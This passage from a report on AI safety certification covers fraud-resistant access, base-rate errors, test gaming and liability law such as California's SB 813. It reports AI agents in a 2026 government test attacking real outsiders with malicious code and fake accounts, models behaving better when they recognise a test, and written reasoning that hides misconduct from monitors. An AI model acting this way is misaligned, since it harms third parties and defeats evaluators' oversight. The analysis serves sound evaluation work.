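Okta has not yet seen passkeys, the type of credential these devices hold, in any of the fraudulent sign-up campaigns it tracks. This is encouraging, but Okta sells passkey support, and fraudsters may have preferred services that did not require them.

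Honest members have to buy a compatible key and avoid losing it. Someone who loses every way of logging in can start recovery with a saved code, but must then wait 48 hours, according to OpenAI. That delay could do serious harm if a researcher is responding to an attack. Without the code, the account may be lost permanently, because support staff cannot override the rules.

#### Short-lived access tokens

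An ordinary API key can work for years, which is convenient for programmers but also useful to thieves. Okta recommends replacing it with a system in which software proves its identity and receives a token that soon expires, so someone who paid $100 for a copied token would get perhaps an hour of use.

Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop allowing long-lived keys. A small security team may have to rewrite scripts that depend on a stored key, and its tools will stop working if the new system fails to issue a token.

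Token expiry is less of an obstacle to a relay station. Its customers never hold the provider's credentials, so an operator who controls the underlying accounts may be able to renew the tokens.

#### Monitoring for changed use

A provider can also monitor accounts for signs that someone else has taken them over, such as a new location or a sudden increase in requests. Of these remedies, monitoring is the most likely to catch a verified researcher who willingly sells access. Customers can help by limiting a key to known internet addresses, which OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber.

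The content of the requests is less revealing. Verified users are allowed to ask for exploits, so a criminal's prompts may look just like those of the hospital's engineer. The provider needs records to investigate properly, so Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data, which might include details of flaws their organisation has not fixed yet.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 5,000 verified users have sold their accounts, and that a detector flags 80% of the sellers and 2% of the honest users. It will flag 40 sellers and 99 honest users, so about seven in ten of the people it flags will be innocent. A researcher travelling to a conference could easily be one of them. Anthropic once built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, according to Okta. Many honest customers also live in those time zones. Anthropic said it would remove the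 system because it had developed other methods.

Providers can reduce the harm by asking flagged users to log in again before cutting off their access. Wrongly removed access can be hard to restore. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and apologised. Their owners had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

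## Can an unsafe AI system earn a genuine certificate?

An issuer can carry out every required check honestly and still certify an unsafe system. The number of these false positives depends on how accurate the test is and how many applicants are unsafe. That number can be surprisingly large, as four ethicists showed early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Why half the immunity passports could have been wrong

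*Passport to freedom?* (Brown, Savulescu and colleagues, 2020) considers the first rapid antibody test that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. The test correctly identifies 94% of people who have antibodies (its *sensitivity*) and 96% of people who don't (its *specificity*). The other 4% of people without antibodies get a false positive.

An estimate from April 2020 held that 3–5% of the UK's 67 million people had already caught the virus. At 4%, and if infection always leads to immunity, there would be 2.68 million immune people and 64.32 million others. If everyone took the test:

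- 94% of the 2.68 million immune people, or 2.52 million, would test positive.
- 4% of the 64.32 million others, or 2.57 million, would test positive too.

About 5.09 million people could then claim an immunity passport, and half of them would not be immune. The test is right for 96% of the people who take it, but people without immunity outnumber the immune by 24 to 1. A small error rate among those without immunity therefore produces as many positive results as the immune people do.

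Brown and colleagues contrast this with a Roche test of at least 99.8% specificity in London, where about 18% of people had antibodies. That comparison changes both the test and the population. The table varies them separately and gives the share of positive results that are false, assuming both tests have a sensitivity of 94%.

| Specificity of the test | UK, 4% immune | London, 18% immune |
|---|---|---|
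| 96% | 50.5% | 16.2% |
| 99.8% | 4.9% | 1.0% |

Brown and colleagues still saw value in an imperfect test. If a government would otherwise lift its lockdown for everyone, releasing only the people who test positive would slow the virus, even if many of them were not immune. An AI certificate should likewise be compared with what would happen if nobody issued one.

### A thousand AI systems

Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a safety certificate and 50 of them are unsafe. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The test passes 95% of the safe systems and fails 80% of the unsafe ones. On average, it certifies 902.5 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, so about 1.1% of the certified systems are unsafe. The certificate is useful, because a customer who picked an applicant at random would have a 5% chance of getting an unsafe system.

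Now suppose developers learn what the test contains and tune their systems to it, so that it catches only 30% of the unsafe ones. The issuer then certifies 35 unsafe systems, which make up 3.7% of all certified systems. The customer is only a little better off than with no certificate, although the issuer has followed its procedure and the paperwork looks the same.

| Unsafe applicants | Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Safe systems certified | Unsafe systems certified | Unsafe share of certified systems |
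|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 902.5 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 902.5 | 35 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 5% | 902.5 | 47.5 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 80% | 760 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 200 | 30% | 760 | 140 | 15.6% |

If the test catches only 5% of unsafe systems, it fails safe and unsafe systems equally often, so the certificate carries no information. Even with the better test, if the certificate attracts bad applicants, as TRUSTe's privacy seal did, and 200 of the 1,000 applicants are unsafe, the certified group is exactly as risky as the original pool.

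The calculation treats AI systems as separate, like people in an antibody survey, but many products run on the same few language models. If a test misses a weakness in one of those models, hundreds of certified products may share it. A bank that buys from two vendors to spread its risk may get the same weakness from both.

### Tuning to a known test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had genuine certificates. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, using a published driving routine, and a car that passed could go on sale. Volkswagen installed software that detected the laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on during it. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

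The laboratory's readings were accurate, but the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. It confessed after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

Volkswagen broke the law, but AI developers can get a flattering score without doing so. In April 2025 Meta announced that its model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation. When LMArena later ranked the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have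 made this clearer. LMArena also changed its own rules. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but if a safety issuer had tested the experimental version and Meta had shown the result to customers of the released version, that would have been a diverted certificate.

A developer can also test many versions and submit whichever does best. Suppose a test catches an unsafe system 80% of the time and its mistakes are random. If the developer of an unsafe system can try five times, the probability of failing every attempt is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The test then catches only a third of unsafe systems, close to the 30% in the example above, even though no one cheated on any attempt. Real mistakes are not fully random, since a glaring flaw will show up every time, so five attempts would usually help a developer less than this.

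Preparing for a test can make a system safer. If a vendor learns that the assessor will look for leaked account numbers and stops its chatbot from leaking them, its customers benefit. The certificate loses its meaning when preparation improves the score without improving the system's behaviour outside the test.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently under test without anyone having planned it, whereas someone at Volkswagen had to write software to cheat emissions tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for the problem of models recognising an evaluation and changing their behaviour as a result.

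This became more than a theoretical concern in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity exercise in which AI models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected to the exercise and created fake accounts to press the developers to accept the code. They refused, and AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

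The conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The instructions for the worst run also mistakenly forbade the intended solution, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

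Still, earlier tests had not singled out Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic rated its behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of an older model, Opus 4.8, while warning that it sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal. After the incident, AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios to test which models would attack an outsider during a cybersecurity exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. This does not contradict the June assessment, which covered many kinds of behaviour, but that assessment would probably not have led a reader to expect such a large difference.

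| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
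| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 would have passed this test with a perfect score. But the reasons for not attacking that appeared in its transcripts were mostly obstacles, such as the difficulty of carrying out the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like this could attack more often when attacking is easier. This breakdown of reasons is only rough, because many transcripts contained several.

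#### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Anthropic replayed the worst run many times without a real internet connection. Bot Mutiny reports that in replays starting from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while newer models did so 0–13% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the replays are limited because the newer models had to continue from a record Mythos 5 had produced, and because another Claude model made up the responses from the outside world.

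Anthropic and AISI agree that the newer Anthropic models attacked much less, but they differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developer intends, may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says it cannot confidently credit the training, because the newer models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs.

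Suppose a model attacks 60% of the time when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 98% of the assessor's runs, the assessor will measure an attack rate of 1.2%. A second model that attacks 1.2% of the time whether or not it suspects a test would get the same score. In ordinary use, if nothing made the first model suspect a test, it would attack 50 times as often as the second.

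AISI does not say that the newer Claude models are like the first model. The newer models' reasoning is some evidence that they are not, since they mostly gave scope or harm as the reason for not attacking. But a model that had recognised the test might give the same reason. AISI's researchers read transcripts from their own version of the replays and thought that recognising the test might partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models.

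More recent figures do not settle the question either. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used tools that read a model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, the audit linked a concrete choice by the model to its recognition of a test, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour, which an issuer would need to know. Until someone measures it, AISI's caution is the better guide for issuing certificates, because an issuer that wrongly credits the training will certify the first model in the example above.

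Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model concludes that nothing around it is real, it may attack because it expects no victims. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it received were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% is hard to interpret. AISI still advises evaluators to take such results seriously. A model's claim that its targets are simulated can be false, as it was when Mythos 5 attacked real developers.

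#### Asking the model

AISI's experiments suggest that an assessor can't rely on asking a model what it would do as a substitute for watching it work. The researchers restarted the original task from a summary of the work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software developer was a real person outside the exercise. As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

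Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said that an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

### Companies that comply on paper

A company can also say one thing and do another. Cihon and colleagues use the term *symbolic adoption* for cases where an applicant adopts a certificate's criteria for show, satisfies the assessor and carries on as before. An AI vendor might write a risk policy that its engineers never read and appoint a safety committee that approves every release in five minutes. An auditor who sees only the policy and the committee's minutes will find no problem.

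A company can sincerely follow a certificate's criteria without achieving their goal, which Cihon and colleagues call *means-ends decoupling*. Their example is a rule that requires AI developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. Once a better dataset appeared, the rule would keep developers from switching to it. A stricter audit would expose the idle safety committee but would only enforce the outdated dataset rule more firmly, so the two failures need different remedies.

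Company certificates usually carry some information, though. Studies that Cihon and colleagues review found that companies certified under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, were more likely to have real environmental practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. Research on the ISO 9000 quality standards found much the same. These are correlations, so well-run companies may just be more likely to seek certification. Like the results from Gujarat, the findings may not apply to AI, whose behaviour is harder to measure than a factory's waste.

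### Can assessors make the test harder to pass undeservedly?

#### Undisclosed tests

The simplest defence against tuning is to keep the test questions secret. Developers still need to know the standard they have to meet, just as learner drivers know the rules of the road without knowing the test route. If secrecy raised the detection rate in the earlier example from 30% to 60%, the unsafe share of certified systems would fall from 3.7% to 2.2%.

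Test questions are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because every question passes through them. An assessor could demand that the developer keep no records, or could write new questions each time, which costs more. If developers can apply repeatedly, they will also learn something from each result.

Keeping tests secret also does little about a model that recognises tests in general, so tests have to resemble ordinary work. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. But such simulations must become more realistic as models improve. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its study of the original incident because the model recognised the simulation too often. Outside tests still catch a good deal. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before the model's public release,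 UK AISI found more unsanctioned attacks from it than from earlier OpenAI models.

#### Deeper access for assessors

AISI could read the full reasoning of every model it tested, and it ran the models with their cybersecurity filters off. Without the reasoning, GPT-5.5's score of 0% would have looked as reassuring as Opus 5.5's. With the filters on, the researchers could not have told whether good behaviour came from the model or the filter. AISI and Anthropic also compared findings, and a few researchers on each side worked from unredacted transcripts. AISI is sharing these with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for further review.

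Deeper access would also help auditors detect symbolic adoption. Cihon and colleagues recommend qualified independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, and who return regularly. An auditor who sat in on the safety committee, or followed one risky release from proposal to approval, would soon notice if nobody ever objected.

But the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments, all of which supported the conclusion that its target was simulated. They also note that a monitoring system at Anthropic would probably have missed the model's misconduct in a separate incident, because the written reasoning made it sound acceptable. AISI lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model, so it could only offer a hypothesis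 about the cause. An issuer that wanted a firmer answer would need access to the training process as well as the finished model, and few developers would readily grant that access.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release model of the same class, would have flagged the attack at once. If that is right, a product could be reasonably safe even if its model is unreliable. A certificate for that product should name the safeguards, because the model would not qualify without them.

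#### Evidence from real use

Car regulators learned from the Volkswagen scandal to measure emissions on the road, and since 2017 the EU has required road tests for new types of car. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what systems do when they work for users. If a model behaved well only because it treated all its work as a test, it would still behave well, and its motive would hardly matter to a customer.

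Monitoring models in use has revealed problems that testing missed. Anthropic tested the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff used the model under monitoring, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's assessment. Developers can also use evidence from incidents to correct an earlier judgement. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

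A clean record takes a long time to build. If a system completes 1,000 tasks without a serious failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A million customers who each gave it one task could still experience up to 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the assessor would need about 3 million tasks without a failure, and the system must not change in the meantime. (A later section covers changes after certification.)

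Someone also has to notice the failures. Anthropic searched its own test records for incidents in which a model had reached the open internet. It used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. A small vendor could not easily afford this, and a search by the company that made the model is weaker evidence than a search by an outsider.

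Observing a system in real use works best for detecting failures that are frequent, visible and inexpensive to fix, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy. It works poorly for detecting whether a system will help someone attack a hospital, because the first clear evidence could be the attack itself. For dangers like that, an issuer has to rely mostly on simulated tests and deep access to the system, and could limit the certificate to a few users or less dangerous tasks while the system's record grows.

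## Does a certificate create pressure to deploy?

Deployment pressure is pressure to release a system or widen its use because it holds a certificate, or to obtain the certificate sooner than the evidence allows. Developers may rush their testing to have the certificate in time for a launch, and issuers may face pressure to grant it. Once they grant it, the holder or its customers may treat it as permission to use the system in ways the issuer never checked. Limiting a certificate to a few users or less dangerous tasks helps only if the holder respects the limits, and a company that has paid for a certificate usually wants to sell as widely as it can.

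Developers can still release most AI systems without a certificate, so the evidence about AI consists mainly of proposals, draft laws and the arguments over them. Some supporters hope that certificates will speed up deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "more confident investment and deployment" among the benefits of outside audits. This would be good if the audits made systems much safer, but not if they increased confidence more than safety.

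### Pressing people back to work

In April 2020, Chile's government planned to issue cards that would free recovered COVID-19 patients from quarantine so that they could return to work. The World Health Organization warned the same month that such certificates could help the virus spread, because people who assumed they were immune might ignore public health advice.

A shop worker on paid leave during a lockdown has a good reason not to come in. If she tests positive for antibodies, her employer may expect her back the next day, although Brown and colleagues calculated that half of positive results could be false. The pressure is worst for people who cannot afford to stay at home, and Phelan feared that some of them would catch the virus on purpose.

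An AI developer is more like an employer than a worker, because it profits from deploying early and much of the risk falls on other people. It needs no outside pressure to deploy, so a certificate matters mainly because it removes a reason to wait.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides how much training pilots need, so Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA required simulator training.

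The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the plane, Boeing staff worried in 2013 that describing MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

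The FAA also delegates much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who act for the regulator while Boeing pays their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, according to the committee. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after MCAS reacted to bad sensor data.

After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and the planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It is hard to imagine the FAA approving a new plane with that forecast. An applicant has to supply evidence that a product is safe to get a certificate, but once the product is certified, people tend to demand strong evidence of danger before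 they stop using it.

But Boeing would have hurried to beat Airbus and avoid pilot training costs even without a regulator, and it might have done fewer checks. The certification requirement shifted some of this commercial pressure onto the FAA. That helps the public only if the issuer can resist the pressure. An AI assessor who depends on the developer for fees and access may find this harder than the FAA did.

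### Ball's case for rewarding certified developers

A voluntary certificate needs a reward to attract developers. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes protection from tort lawsuits, in which an injured person sues whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In Ball's scheme, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer would not have to pay damages when a customer misused its model and hurt someone else. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable if, for example, its own model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

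Ball compares AI to the telephone network and electricity. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, because the network has too many possible uses for the company to answer for all of them. Intelligence has even more uses, so it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. Ball also expects lawyers to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold with few safeguards and that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company had used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, even if it was hardly to blame.

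Lawsuits are also a slow and expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded, compared with 85% under the US scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also says that without a new law, juries with no expertise would set the first real standards for AI, in an order that depends on which cases happen to reach court.

Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, Ball's essay version of the proposal, adds that liability can discourage honesty. If a developer discovers an unlikely but terrible danger that would be expensive to fix, it may prefer to keep quiet so that it can later argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

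The essay also says that Ball's ideal law would be "an accelerant to AI adoption throughout the economy". When a reader suggested insurance instead, Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that insurers cannot price the risks without much more data from real use, and that the proposal was intended to produce that data by speeding up deployment. Certification in this plan is meant to create pressure to deploy. Whether that is wise depends on how much the auditors can learn before release. If their tests miss a danger, the certificate would help spread the system before anyone knew about the danger, and the data on it would come from injuries.

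#### Would developers choose the laxest certifier?

Ball admits that developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. As a remedy, if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that behaved well. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

The threat to revoke a certifier's licence is credible when the certifier is small and has few clients. But if all the leading developers chose the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits because of one company's mistake. Ball calls the mechanism blunt and says that a state would use it only after serious misconduct. Developers might conclude that being lax is safer if they share a certifier with many others.

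A developer could also choose not to seek a certificate. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, points out that a company that believes it is about to release world-changing technology may not care about later lawsuits. It would then have no reason to get one, although its system would be among those that most need checking.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California came close to trying this bargain with SB 813, a bill sponsored by the non-profit Fathom. Ball is a fellow at Fathom but says he had no part in drafting any legislation. The March 2025 draft would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification at the time of an injury would have been a defence against claims for personal injury or property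 damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This went further than the proposal in Ball's paper because it would have protected grossly negligent developers and the companies using their systems.

The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and told clients that certification could become a strategic asset. A group of academics and civil society experts who supported the bill told the committee that AI changes too fast for traditional regulators, and that independent experts could update safety standards more quickly. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, Reason Foundation welcomed the voluntary cooperation but warned lawmakers to be careful about who would judge a company's good faith. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become a certifier, and it told the committee that only a handful of organisations were likely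 to qualify.

The committee thought the draft rewarded having a certificate more than taking care. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not make the company or the developer pay. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, because knowing about them might make the harm look intentional. Three consumer and technology groups added that competitive pressure could lead a developer to rush an unsafe product to market.

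Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary. Courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a company with a meaningful certificate could use it as evidence of care. If the standard was poor, the victim should be able to show that too.

Business groups also opposed the bill, although it offered businesses protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were vague and that the attorney general lacked the necessary technical expertise. The trade group TechNet preferred existing standards bodies such as ISO and feared that industry would have too little say. Companies apparently did not think the protection was worth an uncertain new system, which weakens the idea that they would have rushed to get certified.

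Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person produced evidence that it had not. The presumption would not cover companies using the system. The committee then approved the bill by 10 votes to 0, but it stalled in the appropriations committee on 23 May 2025, according to Plural Policy's action list (2025).

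In October, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that a new version of the bill would change the type of legal protection, after input from a variety of groups (Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025)). By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The Senate floor analysis gives no reason, but it records TechNet's new objection that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

Amendments in July 2026 added the clause about courts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), and the clause remained in the law that the governor signed on 9 September.

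| Version | What certification or an audit would do in court | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional | Developers, and companies using the system |
| May 2025 | Make the court assume reasonable care until the victim produces contrary evidence | Developers |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified | – |
| Signed in September 2026 | Count as relevant evidence, but not settle the case | Potentially either side |

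#### Why the difference matters

The wording affects how much care a developer takes beyond the certificate's requirements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certified chatbot has a 2% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A test that the certificate does not require would cost $300,000 and halve this chance. On average, the test would prevent $500,000 of harm, so it is worth doing. But the developer saves money only if it would have had to pay for the harm.

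| Effect of the certificate | Chance that the developer has to pay for the harm | Developer's expected saving from the test | Does the $300,000 test pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $400,000 | Yes |
| Relevant evidence | 70% | $350,000 | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 40% | $200,000 | No |
| Complete defence | 0% | $0 | No |

The example leaves out reputation, which would give the developer another reason to test. It also assumes the test does not affect the developer's chance of winning in court. In practice, a developer who runs extra tests can more easily show that it took care, so liability would encourage testing more than the table shows. And if the certifier required the test, the developer would have to run it under any of the four rules. The choice between Ball's plan and ordinary liability therefore depends largely on how much the certifiers' standards leave out. They may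 leave out a lot, since experts still disagree about how to test AI.

Ball has a good reply for the largest disasters, which is that companies tend to ignore a risk so big that it would ruin them anyway. If the developer in the example had only $20 million to lose, the test would save it just $160,000 even without any legal protection, so it would skip the test. But this is an argument for making someone else responsible for the rest of the harm, which a liability shield does not do. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Ball's objection that insurers cannot price the risk is serious, but it applies to certifiers as well, because certifying a system does not make an unknown risk known.

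Depp's *Certified Uncertain* describes a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that medical device makers introduced fewer new products while they were defending lawsuits. The slowdown was temporary, and the lawsuits led companies to develop safer devices. Removing liability might therefore bring products to market sooner but give companies less reason to make them safer. Depp opposes both a special strict-liability rule for AI and any automatic defence for companies that pass a federal evaluation.

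### What the enacted law rewards

SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, and the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Nobody has yet seen how companies respond, so the analysis below is inferred from the text on GovBuddy.

**An audit is relevant but not conclusive.** Under this clause, a developer can no longer expect a certificate to win its case, so it has less reason to chase one just before a launch and more reason to keep looking for problems afterwards. The clause refers to an audit performed in line with a standard and does not mention passing, so a developer might cite an audit as a sign of care even if the auditor found faults. But a victim's lawyer could ask what the auditor found and why the developer released the system anyway. Some developers may therefore avoid the most thorough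 audits or, better, fix the faults before release.

**The law doesn't require an audit before a system is released.** This removes the strongest reason to press an auditor for quick approval, but it also means the law won't stop a dangerous release. The pressure could return if large customers began to insist on certificates, as many already do with SOC 2 reports. Under a related clause, failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

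Depp warns that users and jurors may treat a government licence as a warranty. The disclaimer that the state does not endorse any system is meant to prevent this, but the law only requires the agency to publish it on its own website. Customers are more likely to see the vendor's advertisement, and the law doesn't require the vendor to repeat the disclaimer there.

**Payment cannot depend on the result.** The assessed company may pay the auditor a market rate, but it may not offer a bonus for a good report or withhold the fee after a bad one. This stops the crudest kind of pressure, but an auditor who charges $100,000 a year could still lose $400,000 over the next four years by failing a client who then goes elsewhere. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest under a system that also kept them from losing clients this way, but SB 813 lets the company choose its auditor.

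The enacted law dropped one incentive for issuers to be careful. The first draft let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law directs the agency to consider bad practice, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and similar failings, but does not list harm. An auditor who diligently follows a weak standard therefore faces little risk under the law.

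### Do certificates make people less careful?

Waller, Rubin and colleagues tested this idea with immunity passports in 2020. They asked roughly 1,200 British adults to imagine receiving a positive antibody test, and varied how they described it. When the description used the word "immunity", 19% thought they would have no risk of catching the virus in future, compared with 10% when it used "antibody". People who saw no risk were also more likely to plan to wash their hands less. Calling the result a "passport" or "certificate" instead of a "test" made no significant difference.

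This suggests that the claim matters more than the official-looking document. For AI, the label "safe" may do more damage than "tested for leaks of account numbers in March". But the participants were only imagining a test result, and real behaviour can differ. Wright, Steptoe and colleagues followed British adults during the first months of COVID-19 vaccination and found little sign that vaccinated people became less compliant with the rules than similar people who were still waiting.

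Certification may not make companies less careful. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but their injuries and illnesses also fell by about a fifth afterwards, compared with similar workplaces. The certificate did not protect these companies from claims by injured workers, so the study does not show whether companies would stay as careful if a certificate shielded them from liability. Injuries are also easier to count than the failures of an AI system.

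None of these studies tested an AI certificate. Even a small effect on users could be important. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and 20 of them are wrong. Staff check its work and catch 80% of the mistakes, so four reach customers. The vendor then improves the chatbot to earn a certificate, and only 10 answers are wrong. If the staff now trust it more and catch just half of the mistakes, five reach customers, one more than before, even though the chatbot makes half as many.

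The bank might also start using the certified chatbot for mortgage advice, which the assessor never tested. This is fairly simple to remedy, because the certificate can state which uses it covers and the bank can check them before using the chatbot for something new. The issuer has much less influence over how closely the bank's staff read the chatbot's answers.

### When certification slows a release, and when nobody asks for it

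A certificate required before release can also hold a system back, as the approval process does with new drugs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a rule in June 2026. The Assembly committee quotes him as arguing that qualified outsiders should test the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. Under such a rule, a developer could not launch first and seek the certificate later, but it would have a strong incentive to press the tester for a quick answer, as Boeing pressed the FAA.

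Delay does not guarantee better testing. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports Ball's complaint that the US government's voluntary tests had become an approval process in which nobody knew what a lab had to do to get a model cleared. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily that June, which a later section covers. If developers do not know the standard, they may spend the delay lobbying instead of fixing problems. Ball would prefer government-certified auditors to check each lab against its own published safety framework. An audit of the whole company need not happen just before a launch, so auditors might feel less pressure over any single release, but they might also miss a fault in one model.

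Developers hurry even without certificates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Competition was enough to cause this. By July 2026, California had not enacted any law requiring independent audits of AI, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had removed audit requirements from several bills, including the one that became the state's main law on the most powerful models. In a market like this, a voluntary certificate adds pressure only if it makes an early release more profitable.

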